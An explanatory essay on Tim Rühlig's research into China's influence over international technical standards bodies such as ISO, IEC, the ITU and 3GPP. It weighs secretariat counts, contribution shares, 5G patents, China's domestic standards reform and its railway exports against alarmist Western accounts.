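# Tim Rühlig's research on China's influence over international technical standards

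## What are technical standards, and why did China's role in them cause alarm?

Tim Rühlig is a political scientist who studies how much influence China has over international technical standards, how it gained that influence, and what power it confers. He has worked at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, the German Council on Foreign Relations and the EU Institute for Security Studies. For decades his subject interested few people outside engineering, but around 2020 a number of mostly American analysts began to warn that China was taking over the committees that write the world's standards.

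### Standards, patents and lock-in

A technical standard is a voluntary specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of safety or quality. *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (Rühlig, 2023) gives USB and Wi-Fi as examples. USB covers cables, connectors and the protocols that run over them, so one company's charger fits another company's phone. Wi-Fi lets devices from different companies connect to the same wireless network.

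Technical standards are voluntary; the World Trade Organization (WTO) defines a standard as a document "with which compliance is not mandatory". But the commercial pressure to comply is strong, since a device that doesn't support USB or Wi-Fi will sell only to a niche. There is also some legal pressure. Fägersten and Rühlig (2019), in *China's standard power and its geopolitical implications for Europe*, point out that WTO law uses international standards as a reference point for judging whether a country's own rules amount to a trade barrier.

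Experts negotiate and publish formal standards through organisations called standards bodies. De facto standards become established through market share or use in projects, without going through such a body. Microsoft's Windows is the usual example. Software companies write programs for it because so many customers already have it. Infrastructure can also create de facto standards. Once a contractor has built a railway to its home country's specifications for signalling and voltage, later trains and spare parts have to match. This may lead to lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier or group of suppliers because changing to another standard costs too much.

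Many standards also contain patented technology. A standard-essential patent (SEP) is one that anyone who implements the standard must use, and so must license. Without limits, the owner of such a patent could shut out competitors or charge whatever it liked. Patent holders therefore have to offer licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms, and courts around the world enforce this obligation. Licensing can still bring in a good deal of money. If the 5G mobile standard includes a technology Huawei has patented, everyone who builds 5G equipment owes Huawei a fee, as Emily de La Bruyère explains in her chapter of *China's Digital Ambitions* (2022), a report from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) in the United States. Seaman (2020) cites a popular Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies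 make standards.

### Four standards bodies

Thousands of organisations write standards. Four of them matter most in the debate about China, and they differ in who belongs and who decides.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets standards for almost everything, from soap to spacecraft, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets them for electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national standards bodies, one for each country. China's is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, while the American one, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private organisation. ISO has more than 250 active technical committees, and each national body chooses whether to join each committee as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer, which can only comment.

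Working groups of experts draft the text, and these experts are supposed to act independently of their countries. Countries then vote on the draft. Under ISO's rules, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The final text must then pass a second ballot with the same thresholds. A small group of countries therefore cannot pass a standard that most others oppose, though just over a quarter of the voters can block one.

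Each committee has a chair and a secretariat, its administrative lead, which one national member holds. Both are supposed to be neutral, and the guidance Standards Norway provides for ISO chairs describes the chair as impartial and as representing no single country. People who attend the meetings are less sure that this ensures neutrality. "A chair with an agenda can steer conversation," a delegate to another standards body told de La Bruyère. Researchers writing about China therefore often count secretariats and chairs.

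The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Each state has one vote in its standardization arm, ITU-T. *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards* (Feldgoise and Sheehan, 2021) contrasts this with the private-sector leadership of other bodies. Companies and universities can also pay to take part, with annual fees that range from about $4,000 for a university to almost $35,000 for a corporation, according to de La Bruyère. The technical work happens in study groups, each with its own field, where participants submit documents called contributions to propose a standard or a change to one. In October 2021, a single meeting of the study group on smart cities and connected devices dealt with 94 contributions.

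The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. It is not a legal entity, and is run jointly by seven regional and national standards bodies (two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States). Companies join through one of the seven, and their engineers submit and debate contributions and elect the chairs of the technical groups. Under the procedures of 3GPP (2025), the top coordinating group must seek consensus. If that fails, the seven partners have one vote each, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast, or five of seven if all vote. The technical groups below can also hold formal votes among the companies. Members must declare which corporate group they belong to, and this declaration is used to determine voting rights.

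A national government therefore has an obvious way to influence ITU-T and, through its national standards body, a fairly direct way to influence ISO and IEC. In 3GPP, it would have to work through companies.

### Private industry as the yardstick

Rühlig judges China's conduct against what he calls an ideal type of standard-setting, a simplified model shaped by European and American practice. In this model, private experts write voluntary standards by consensus and for technical purposes. Global industry consortia in information and communications technology come close to the model in who takes part. In the figures he cites, vendors and other commercial organisations make up 93.6% of participants and government agencies 0.2%.

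Europe and the United States set standards differently within this tradition. Europe has a hierarchy. Each EU state recognises a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, and the EU recognises three European ones. If a national standard contradicts a European standard, the national one lapses automatically. The European Commission can also ask these bodies for standards that explain how to meet a regulation. Following such a standard is voluntary, but a product that does so is presumed to comply with the law.

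In the United States, nearly 300 accredited organisations develop competing and sometimes contradictory standards, and market competition determines which ones are adopted. ANSI represents the country in ISO and IEC but has no authority over the other organisations. The federal government still plays a role. Rühlig notes that it set aside $1.24 billion in 2023 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does research and promotes American standardisation. Europe has no equivalent, so he considers the American system more state-led in that respect.

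Rühlig acknowledges that standard-setting has never been as polite in practice as in the model, and de La Bruyère gives an example. In 2007, ISO's members voted on Microsoft's file format for its Office programs, and Microsoft reportedly filled national delegations with supporters and bought votes. ISO approved the format. The warnings about China describe some of the same tactics, but backed by a government.

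### The alarmed view

Many of the early warnings concerned China Standards 2035, a research programme on standards strategy launched by the Chinese standards administration in 2018. In April 2020 de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the consultancy Horizon Advisory, described it as a plan "to write international rules" in *China's next plan to dominate international tech standards*, carried by IPS News. They saw it as the bolder successor to Made in China 2025, the government's programme for upgrading manufacturing. They argued that China had won a strong position in making certain goods and would now set the rules for them. One example was drones, where the Chinese company DJI had a near monopoly on commercial models and the standards administration was preparing an international standard for classifying civil drones. They acknowledged that the plan's details were still unpublished and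 inferred its intent from two years of preparatory documents and an official work programme for 2020. Later that month Kharpal (2020), in *Power is 'up for grabs'*, told CNBC readers to expect a "15-year blueprint" for setting global standards.

The best-known account of how China might get its rules through standards committees is *Stacking the Deck*, which Daniel Russel, a former US assistant secretary of state, and Blake Berger wrote for the Asia Society Policy Institute in November 2021. They see a deliberate strategy that has made it easier for China to win approval for its own proposals and to resist those it dislikes. According to their list of methods, quoted in Defense One's *China Wants to Write the Tech Rules for 5G* (2021), China places its nationals in senior posts, brings more of its technology companies into the standards bodies, takes on secretariats and working groups, and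 pushes Chinese companies to vote for Chinese proposals. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already made much the same charge in *The China Model* (2020), accusing the Chinese government of "installing Chinese nationals in key leadership and functionary positions".

The charge of bloc voting rests heavily on one episode. In 2016 the members of 3GPP had to choose channel codes for 5G, which let a receiver correct errors in a transmission. Huawei backed one called the polar code. Du Chuanzhong, a Chinese academic whom de La Bruyère quotes, writes that at the decisive meeting in Reno "almost all Chinese companies coordinated tacitly" in its favour, which he attributes to nationalism. Laura Bate of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US body on cyber policy, told a Defense One audience that the representative of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker,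 first voted for a rival proposal from the American company Qualcomm. After a furious reaction in China, she said, Lenovo changed its vote and its co-founder promised that the company would never again oppose China's preferred standard. The Wall Street Journal also reported in 2021, as summarised in TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to "manipulate" the ITU*, that officials had instructed Chinese delegates at two or more telecoms meetings to vote for Huawei's proposal regardless of its technical merit.

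In her chapter for NBR, De La Bruyère argues more generally that other governments leave standards to companies, which follow their own interests and often compete with their compatriots. The Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the state institutions it directs) treats standards as a source of national power and can get its companies, universities and agencies to act together. One ISO delegate told her, "Other countries' delegates act like individuals. China's act like a group." Because China also has a large market and industrial capacity, she thinks no other country is likely to keep up. She grants that China is not the most significant player in ISO or IEC. Her case there depends on growth in the number of ISO committee secretariats China holds, which rose by 73% between 2011 and 2020 while the American and Japanese numbers hardly moved. She thinks China's position in the telecoms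 bodies is much stronger.

These writers' fears are partly commercial. Whoever sets a standard early collects royalties and has a head start on the products, and established standards are hard to replace. The fears are also political. Russel and Berger think China's efforts strengthen its push for "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders, and Bate worries about standards that make surveillance easier. Such warnings were still appearing in September 2025, when DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* described China as flooding international bodies with engineers, diplomats and lobbyists, with votes from friendly governments already arranged.

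### Rühlig's two questions

Rühlig was working on the subject before most of these texts appeared. In 2019, as a research fellow at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, he published the policy brief with Björn Fägersten on what China's "standard power" meant for Europe. The brief covered reform inside China, the international bodies, and the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), China's programme to finance and build infrastructure abroad. In 2021, he and Tobias ten Brink published "The Externalization of China's Technical Standardization Approach" in the journal *Development and Change*. His article "Chinese Influence through Technical Standardization Power" appeared online in 2022 and in the *Journal of Contemporary China* in 2023. In June 2023, by then at the German Council on Foreign Relations, he testified before the US commission that had raised the alarm in 2020.

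Rühlig's research separates the question of how much influence China has from the question of what it can use that influence for, which the alarmed texts tend to treat as one. Nobody can measure influence directly, so researchers count proxies such as secretariats, contributions and patents, each of which captures something a little different. A country might hold many secretariats because its industry is large and inventive, yet gain little political leverage from them. It might also gain leverage over a neighbour by building its railways, without submitting any documents to ISO. In his testimony, Rühlig divides the question of what the influence can be used for into risks to supply chains, to national security, to values such as human rights, and to the competitiveness of European and American industry.

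## How much influence does China have in the international standards bodies?

China has gained influence in all four of these bodies, but Rühlig finds that it does not dominate ISO or IEC. Its position is stronger in the ITU and in 3GPP's work on 5G, though its apparent strength depends on the measure used. In 2021 Chinese organisations submitted more than half of all contributions to the ITU's study groups, yet China chaired only one of the eleven groups in the study period that began in 2022.

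### What the proxies measure

In *Chinese influence through technical standardization power* (2023), Rühlig uses seven proxies for influence, as well as primary sources and interviews. The abstract does not list the proxies. His report for the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021), names six: leadership posts, participation, contributions, standard-essential patents, the judgement of standards experts, and the role of standards in Belt and Road Initiative projects.

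Leadership posts give some control over a committee's agenda, but a simple count of posts treats all committees as equally important. For example, China obtained the ISO secretariats for brain-computer interfaces and for management consultancy in 2022, and both count the same toward its total.

Participation data show where a country can vote, comment and make proposals, but not whether others accept its proposals. Contribution counts relate more closely to the text of a standard, but a company can raise its count by splitting one proposal into several. Chinese subsidies tied to numerical targets encourage this.

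SEPs show who stands to earn money from a standard. Rühlig doesn't consider them the best measure of influence, partly because the databases record only what companies declare. Companies declare which of their patents might become essential to a standard while it is still being negotiated. Nobody checks comprehensively afterwards whether those patents became essential, and observers assume that all companies declare too many.

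Experts who attend the meetings can judge quality, which a count doesn't measure. But each knows only a few committees, and many work for competitors of the Chinese companies they judge. Standards in BRI projects are the hardest to measure. They spread outside the standards bodies and no register of them exists, so Rühlig has to rely on examples.

The counts also group contributions by the nationality of the organisation, so a contribution from Huawei counts as Chinese whether or not the government had any interest in it. *The effect of Chinese government policy on transnational internet standard-setting* argues that Chinese policy helps companies take part in the bodies that write internet standards but leaves them mostly free of government constraints once they are there. If the same is true in other standards bodies, counts of Chinese activity overstate the party-state's influence.

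### ISO and IEC

China held 5.0% of ISO secretariats in 2011, 8.2% in 2018 and 9.4% in 2022, according to calculations by DIN, Germany's national standards body. The number held by the United States fell from 119 to 92 in the decade before Rühlig's testimony.

The 73% growth that worried de La Bruyère therefore started from a low base, as did China's growth in the IEC. The Diplomat's *Should the West Fear China's Increasing Role in Technical Standard Setting* (2021) reports that the number of IEC secretariats China held rose by 67% between 2011 and 2020. In May 2023 China still had only 14, compared with Germany's 38.

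The table uses Rühlig's figures for that month to compare two proxies for influence: how many committees and subcommittees each of six leading countries had joined as a participating member, and how many secretariats it held.

| Country | Committees joined, ISO | Committees joined, IEC | Total joined | Secretariats, ISO | Secretariats, IEC | Total secretariats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 746 | 191 | 937 | 78 | 14 | 92 |
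| Germany | 706 | 190 | 896 | 131 | 38 | 169 |
| United Kingdom | 704 | 172 | 876 | 75 | 19 | 94 |
| Japan | 648 | 185 | 833 | 81 | 23 | 104 |
| France | 634 | 169 | 803 | 80 | 22 | 102 |
| United States | 554 | 171 | 725 | 92 | 27 | 119 |

China ranks first of the six countries in participation but last in secretariats, while the United States ranks last in participation and second in secretariats. Both rankings use accurate figures from the same month and the same two organisations, so a writer could use them to argue either that China leads the world in standards or that it trails France.

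Secretariats are probably a better guide to influence than participation. The United States has the lowest participation figure of the six, but few people would call it the least influential. Its figure is low partly because many American standards organisations regard themselves as international and the country doesn't give ISO and IEC priority. GMT8 Press' *China has become one of the leading members* (2025) puts China's participation at 99% of ISO's committees and subcommittees. If that is roughly right, China's participation can hardly rise any further, even if its influence grows.

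*Participation in ISO*, by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), found much the same contrast in November 2021. China ranked first in ISO by participation, with 732 committees, but sixth by secretariats, with 68. By May 2023 it had passed the United Kingdom to rank fifth by secretariats.

China's share of ISO's committee secretariats also varied widely by industry around its 9.4% average. In metallic materials it held 24.1%, compared with Germany's 15.2%. It narrowly led France in chemicals and food, with 13.1% to 12.7%, and was close behind the United States in transport and packaging, with 15.5% to 17.1%. In machinery it held 8.1%, compared with 21.5% for the United States. China's national standards strategy lists health and the environment among its priorities, but the country held just 0.8% in health, environmental and medical equipment, compared with Germany's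 26.1%.

China has tended to gain new posts in fields that its industrial policy favours. Between 2015 and 2020 it gained ISO and IEC secretariats in fields including rare earths, foundry machinery, high-voltage direct current transmission and smart-grid interfaces. In 2022 it took five of the nine new ISO posts. Obtaining the secretariat of a new committee is easier than taking over an existing one, so a latecomer's gains will be concentrated in newer fields.

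### Do Chinese secretariats favour Chinese standards?

A statistic that Rühlig takes from de La Bruyère's chapter for NBR suggests that secretariats may not be as neutral in practice as they are expected to be. China had recommended 50% of the standards that working groups with a Chinese secretariat published in 2019 and 2020, compared with an "overall rate" of around 25%.

It isn't clear what the 25% refers to, but it could be China's share of recommendations across all working groups. If so, a gap would appear even if every secretariat were neutral, because countries tend to lead committees in fields where their industry is strong. China produces most of the world's rare earths and holds the secretariat for rare earths, so its experts would probably propose many of the standards anyway.

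The 25% could also be the average share that a country achieves in the groups it leads. That would be more worrying, because China would then be benefiting twice as much from leading a committee as other countries do. But many of China's committees are new, and a country that has just persuaded ISO to open a field will probably propose the first few standards in it, while an old German-led committee has had decades to attract proposals from elsewhere. The figure fits bias and specialisation about equally well. Comparing the same committees before and after a change of secretariat would help distinguish the two.

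Independent work supports Rühlig's finding that China's influence is growing. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China has dramatically increased its participation and leadership in ISO and IEC.

A count of finished standards gives a much lower figure than any of these proxies. The European Chamber put China's share of international technical standards at 1.8% when it published Rühlig's report in December 2021, according to Reuters' *European business says technical standards new battleground for China, rest of world* (2021). This figure is useful evidence against talk of a takeover, but it is a poor guide to who is writing the next standards. Countries have built up the existing stock over many decades, so a newcomer's share of it will stay small for a long time.

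### The ITU

China's presence in ITU-T has grown much faster. China had 15 members there in late 2012, 46 in July 2019 and 100 by May 2023, more than the 83 from the United States. But 42 of the 100 were academic members, which have less influence. Among sector members, the most influential type, the United States had 34 and China had 28.

In his testimony, Rühlig says that China's share of contributions to the study groups rose from 28.8% in 2012 to 54.4% in 2021. He takes both numbers from Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a report on China's role in standards for emerging technologies.

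ITU-T members can sign up to support a work item, which is a project to write or revise a standard. Chinese companies supported about 23% of all work items, but many items name no supporters. Among those that do, the Chinese share is more than 65%. This higher figure covers only part of ITU-T's work, but the 23% figure may understate Chinese involvement because the items without named supporters may also have had Chinese backing.

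China's influence looks more modest when measured by leadership posts, at least at the top. China chaired one of the 11 study groups in the 2022–2024 period, down from two in the period before, while Japan and South Korea chaired two each. It also held 8.7% of the vice-chairs, slightly less than before. Its share was larger in the working groups, where it held 24.2% of the chairs, followed by Japan with 15.2%. 9DASHLINE's *How China became the standard maker* reports that China held eight of the 39 chair and vice-chair posts in the ITU's 5G-related bodies in September 2018, also more than any other country.

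China does a large part of the drafting in ITU-T and leads many of the smaller groups, but it doesn't control the top posts. Its activity hasn't always brought results. Its best-known proposal, "New IP", was a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, and it failed in the ITU. China also came late to standards for quantum technologies.

In other cases, the counts understate China's influence. Rühlig notes that China does not dominate smart-city standards in ITU-T by numbers. But Exovera found that Chinese editors led the work on every standard for the key performance indicators of smart cities, the metrics used to compare cities. Whoever writes these indicators can influence what level of security or data sharing seems acceptable, so a few such standards may matter more than dozens of routine contributions.

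### 5G in 3GPP

China submitted 31.5% of contributions to the 5G standard, up from 22.4% for 4G. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures from IPlytics, a German company that analyses patents and standards. Sweden, the home of Ericsson, came second with 18.9%, followed by Finland, the home of Nokia, with 13.4%. The United States had 11%. Sweden and Finland together submitted slightly more than China.

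Several companies often sign the same contribution. Analysts can credit only the company listed first or divide the credit equally, so that each of four signatories gets a quarter. China ranks first by every method of assigning credit that IPlytics used. But counting only accepted contributions is a better measure of influence, and it puts China near the top, slightly behind EU companies.

The patent data show a similar gap between quantity and importance. Chinese companies hold about a third of declared 5G SEPs, more than those of any other country, compared with an estimated share of around 6% of 4G SEPs in 2011. Other analysts' estimates of the 5G share vary, and some are smaller, though Chinese companies feature prominently in all of them. But when IPlytics used proxies for the patents' technical relevance, the Chinese ones scored lower than those of the other major 5G countries and regions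 (Europe, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Canada).

The Brussels think tank ECIPE (2023) concludes that European and American companies remain "the main engine behind new technological standards", a somewhat more sceptical view of China's influence than the contribution counts suggest. This is compatible with a Chinese lead in 5G contributions if Western companies supply more of the important ideas. The accepted contributions and the relevance scores are weak evidence that they do, but they don't support the claim that Chinese participation in 5G was mostly unimportant.

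### Has quality caught up with quantity?

For many years, European and American participants complained that Chinese delegates submitted many weak proposals, which committees regularly rejected. Sometimes the participants couldn't see a proposal's technical purpose. This is a serious problem for any measure of influence based on the number of proposals, particularly because China's policy documents set numerical targets, which give people a reason to submit more.

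Rühlig thinks some of these concerns may still be justified but that the quality of Chinese work has clearly improved. By March 2019 China had proposed 11 standards in ISO and IEC for the Internet of Things, the network of connected devices from thermostats to factory sensors. The two organisations had approved almost half of them and rejected none. This is a small piece of evidence from one field, but the result would be surprising if Chinese submissions were still generally poor.

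He also points to the kinds of documents China now leads. In the ITU these include roadmaps, terminologies and reference architectures, which describe the parts of a system and how they fit together. Later standards use their definitions and categories, so a country that drafts them can shape a field early on without submitting an unusual number of documents. Counting submissions overstated China's influence when committees were rejecting much of what it submitted, and may now miss some of it.

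### Newer figures

Rühlig's ITU figures stop with the study period that ended in 2024, and his 3GPP figures stop at 5G, although 3GPP has since begun work on 6G. Recent figures for ISO and IEC come mostly from the Chinese authorities. According to TMTPost's *今年1至8月中国牵头制定国际标准214项* (2026), China's standards administration counted 214 ISO and IEC standards that China had led between January and August 2026. China also submitted 288 new proposals, including some on solid-state batteries and data sets for humanoid robots, and took on 14 chairs and secretariats.

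In October 2026, a Chinese expert also became the first chair of an IEC subcommittee on smart manufacturing (Global Times, *Chinese expert elected inaugural chair of new IEC subcommittee on advanced manufacturing*, 2026). The subcommittee's work includes digital factories and industrial data spaces, so the post continues the pattern of Chinese gains in new and strategically important fields.

These figures make it very likely that China's role is still growing, but they don't show how it compares with other countries' roles. The standards administration gave no total for all members, and it counted chairs and secretariats together, so one can't add the 14 new posts to the 78 secretariats of 2023. Most of the other leading countries also made small gains. Between ISO's 2022 and 2023 figures, the number of German secretariats rose from 131 to 133 and the American number from 92 to 93, while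 the British number fell from 76 to 75.

The boldest of the newest claims concern artificial intelligence. Rühlig described China in 2023 as highly influential in the ITU's work on AI but did not give a share. In November 2026, Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that count from China's market regulator, which oversees standards. Of the 78, 29 are general standards on topics such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also said that China and several other countries had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which it called the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI.

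Xinhua doesn't break the 78 down by standards body, which matters because Chinese participants may have more influence in some bodies than in others. The main committee for general AI standards in ISO and IEC is SC 42, a joint subcommittee that the two organisations set up in 2017 with the American body ANSI as its secretariat. A standard that passes through SC 42 needs the support of American, European and Japanese experts, while one for AI in smart cities might come from an ITU study group in which Chinese participants do most of the drafting. Nearly two-thirds of the 78 are for particular applications, so the count may reflect how widely Chinese industry uses AI more than any control over the general rules.

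Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025), are more cautious about China's prospects. They examined Chinese policy documents on AI standards and argue that rivalry with the United States has restricted what China can achieve through international committees, where its proposals now meet more scepticism. They also think that weak basic research makes it harder for Chinese companies to set de facto standards beyond specific applications. In their account, the government has responded by promoting open-source AI and directing more of its standards diplomacy towards developing countries. The regulator's count suggests that the committees are still open to China, especially for applied standards. Neither source shows how many of these standards are used by companies outside China.

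## How does the Chinese state build its influence?

In *The Externalization of China's Technical Standardization Approach*, Rühlig and ten Brink (2021) write that the most technologically advanced countries have always carried their domestic standards systems abroad, which they call externalization. The industry-led procedures of the ideal type began as European and American practices. China is now exporting a state-centric system, in which companies take part but the party-state steers, funds and coordinates. Rühlig and ten Brink think this could significantly reshape how the world makes standards.

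Rühlig's research examines 5G, where companies negotiate formal standards in standards bodies, and Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) railways, where Chinese specifications become de facto standards. It checks interviews against policy documents and other sources in both cases. This design can show how China's practices work, but it is less suited to showing how much of China's rise those practices caused, because there is no country with a comparable market and engineering workforce but no party-state.

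### A domestic system with two tiers

For decades, Chinese companies could help write standards only inside institutions run by ministries or local governments. Many of these standards were mandatory, so they didn't meet the WTO's definition of a standard. The government began a reform in March 2015, and a new Standardization Law took effect in January 2018. Rühlig describes this as a change from a state-controlled system to a state-centric one.

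China now has five types of standard in two tiers. The state tier consists of national standards, sector standards (which ministries oversee) and local standards. The market tier consists of association standards, which industry associations write, and enterprise standards, which companies write for themselves.

The reform loosened control by reducing the number of mandatory national standards from roughly 10,000 to a little over 2,000. But many people in China still treat voluntary national standards as compulsory, and local authorities can use local standards to protect local suppliers. Private companies sit on the committees for national and sector standards, though ministry research institutes often run the secretariats.

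Formally, the party-state has very little control over association standards, because any association registered as an NGO can issue them without a licence. European and Chinese practitioners told Rühlig privately that officials steer the process anyway. An association standard carries more weight if a regulation refers to it or a party-state institution requested it. Officials also informally encourage associations to work on particular topics. For enterprise standards, the government has run a "top runner" competition since 2018 that awards prizes to the ones it considers best. The party-state can therefore influence which of the competing standards in the market tier matter without having to write them itself.

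Rühlig surveyed member companies for his European Chamber report and interviewed some of them. They ranked state institutions as the most important participants in Chinese standard-setting, followed by research institutions and state-owned enterprises, with private and foreign companies well behind. Many European companies face voting restrictions or are excluded from informal coordination in China, which may have influenced their answers.

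Rühlig obtained figures from SESEC on who employs China's registered standards experts, and these are less lopsided. Private Chinese companies employ 28%, the largest single group. State-owned enterprises employ 25%, research institutions 14% and government agencies 6%, or about 45% together. Joint ventures and foreign-owned companies employ only 6%. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* reports that private-sector experts now drive much of the work in national and sector committees, while state institutions keep formal leadership. That would explain why private companies supply so many experts but still rank low in the survey.

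Some analysts think the system has become less distinctive. Gong and Zhang, in *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, describe a public-private partnership in "complete alignment with international practices". A Compass Lexecon slide presentation of the same title claims only "partial convergence" with the Western model, under government coordination. Rühlig's evidence fits partial convergence better.

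### China Standards 2035 and the Outline of 2021

China Standards 2035, the supposed masterplan, was a research project that the standards administration ran with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, responded to its recommendations with a National Standardization Outline. They left out several proposals that were controversial within the party-state, including one to reduce the five types of standard to two.

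They also left out a BRI Regional Standards Forum, which Rühlig knew about from private documents and interviews with Chinese officials in 2019. Experts from BRI countries would have met there to coordinate before ISO and IEC negotiations and to write regional standards. Rühlig thinks such a forum would have undermined the existing bodies. He thinks China could still pursue the idea, which has so far lacked consensus. Fuchs reports in *Cooperation and Contestation* (2024) that the plan was still on hold in January 2024. The leadership's decision to leave out the proposal that did most to bypass ISO makes it unlikely that China Standards 2035 was a settled plan for world domination.

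The Outline is still ambitious. It gives international work the same weight as domestic work, and promises more resources and closer cooperation with BRI countries. It also invites international standards organisations to base themselves in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), an American think tank, thought it nudged China towards a greater role for industry, and expected much of its impact to depend on how the country's sprawling bureaucracy carried it out.

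The Chinese leadership has set a target of adopting 85% of international standards. But by one estimate that Rühlig cites, from Rhodium Group and BusinessEurope, China's adoption rate fell from 69% in 1998 to 21% in 2017, though he warns that such calculations vary. China may simply see the international standards bodies as a means of gaining influence. Rühlig also suggests that Chinese standards officials may be resisting their leadership's policy because writing a new standard gives them more work than adopting a foreign one.

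### Four practices inside the standards bodies

In his testimony, Rühlig identifies seven practices behind China's influence. American and European companies also use all of them, but in China the party-state pays for and organises more of the work. Four of the seven apply mostly to formal standards: building technical expertise, moving first, funding participation and presenting a united position.

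Expertise matters because committees are supposed to choose standards on technical merit. In the West, public money is vital for basic research, but companies produce most of the innovations that are mature enough to standardise. In China, the party-state also supports companies in fields it considers strategic. Huawei has reportedly received large tax breaks, soft loans and export credits. Chinese companies have also acquired foreign expertise, often with state funds, both legally through takeovers and illegally through cyberespionage. Rühlig cautions that Huawei and others may have less technical ability than their research spending suggests.

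Companies everywhere try to commercialise a technology early, since a working product helps persuade a standards committee and established standards change slowly. In China the state takes on much of the financial risk of doing so. It sponsored the world's largest 5G trial area, in the Yangtze River Delta, and instructed state-controlled mobile operators to build "standalone" 5G, which doesn't depend on the older 4G network. Western operators tended to upgrade their 4G networks because this required less investment.

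Taking part in standards committees is expensive. Germany's DIN gets around 10% of its budget from public authorities and most of the rest from membership fees and selling standards. Many Chinese municipalities pay companies to develop standards. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to RMB 30,000 for contributions to international standards. Elsewhere, support can reach RMB 1 million. Caps on the subsidies reduce but don't remove the incentive to submit many weak proposals.

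Finally, companies from the same country usually have conflicting interests. In Europe and the United States, industry resolves these conflicts itself or leaves them to committees in private standards bodies. The Chinese government set up the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group in 2013 to bring together ministries, research institutes and technology companies, and created a similar group for 6G in 2019. Rühlig thinks observers often overestimate China's unity. He says state institutions help companies coordinate before international meetings but do not define their priorities. Compass Lexecon lists Apple and Samsung among the participants in the industry ministry's 6G group, which would make it a poor place to plan a purely Chinese voting bloc.

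### The polar code and New IP

Rühlig cites the Chinese companies' support for Huawei's polar code at the 2016 meeting in Reno as an example of successful coordination. Such unity is more useful in 3GPP, where companies take part in their own right, than in ISO, where China has one vote however many of its companies agree.

The polar code, which Huawei supported, became the standard for 5G's control channels. These channels carry the signals that manage a connection. LDPC, a rival code supported by Qualcomm, became the standard for the data channels, which carry the user's traffic.

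The party-state's role is less clear. Rühlig relies on Du Chuanzhong's account of tacit coordination, which is evidence that Chinese participants voted as a bloc but not that the government ordered them to. The Carnegie Endowment considers it an open question how often anyone has forced Chinese participants to vote for Huawei. The bloc vote also does not mean that the polar code was technically weak, since Huawei could have needed the support of other Chinese participants to get even a good proposal through.

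Supporters of New IP, Huawei's proposal for a new internet protocol, first took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers maintain the internet's existing protocols. The IETF rejected it. They then took it to the ITU, where governments have more power. It failed there too, and later reappeared in a limited form in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body.

Rühlig thinks central coordination makes it easier to move a rejected proposal from one body to another, a practice known as forum shopping. But coordination among Chinese participants couldn't give anyone else a reason to adopt New IP. Even the ITU, probably the most favourable of the major bodies for China, didn't accept it. Similarly, Rühlig says that moving first with a proposal succeeds only if participants from several countries have an interest in the standard.

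### Railways, loans and lock-in

China spreads de facto standards through the other three practices: building large companies, offering package deals abroad and creating long-term dependence. Its railway exports combine all three.

Microsoft's size helped it set standards, and the Chinese party-state deliberately creates companies of comparable weight. In 2013 it dismantled the railways ministry and created the China Railways Corporation, which manages railway development, pricing and construction and coordinates the industry. At least 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 engineering and research centres take instructions from the party-state on railway research.

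Abroad, China offers loans and construction companies together, and Rühlig says it requires the recipient to accept Chinese technical standards in return. For the Jakarta–Bandung high-speed railway in Indonesia, for example, the China Development Bank lent the money and the China Railways Corporation built the line to Chinese standards. Chinese state-owned builders also used Chinese standards for the Ethiopia–Djibouti railway. The China–Laos railway follows the same pattern and is part of a planned network that would run from Yunnan in southern China to Singapore.

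After construction, the customer can be locked into buying from Chinese companies, possibly for decades, if only they make equipment that fits the finished line. European standards experts told Rühlig in 2021 that Chinese standards are often less flexible, and so harder to adapt, than European or international ones.

Rühlig's evidence that these railways use Chinese standards comes partly from Chinese state media and promotional material, whose producers have an interest in making the standards sound widespread. One example is a Global Times commentary urging Western countries to adapt to Chinese standards. Lock-in also depends on how much the standards differ from those used elsewhere. Rühlig lists track gauge as a possible cause, but China's main lines use the same 1,435 mm gauge as most European lines. The Jakarta–Bandung line also uses GSM-R, a railway radio system developed in Europe.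 Signalling and train control are more likely to tie a customer to Chinese suppliers.

Later evidence from Indonesia further complicates the picture. Wijaya (2024) reports in *Jakarta–Bandung High-Speed Railway* that Chinese companies won the US$5.5 billion contract for the line in 2015 after intense competition with Japan. It was the first time China had exported its entire high-speed rail industry chain. Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, attributes the win to looser financing terms. China also promised joint ventures and technology transfer, which Japan did not. Indonesia therefore chose between two offers, and its companies hold 60% of the consortium that runs the line.

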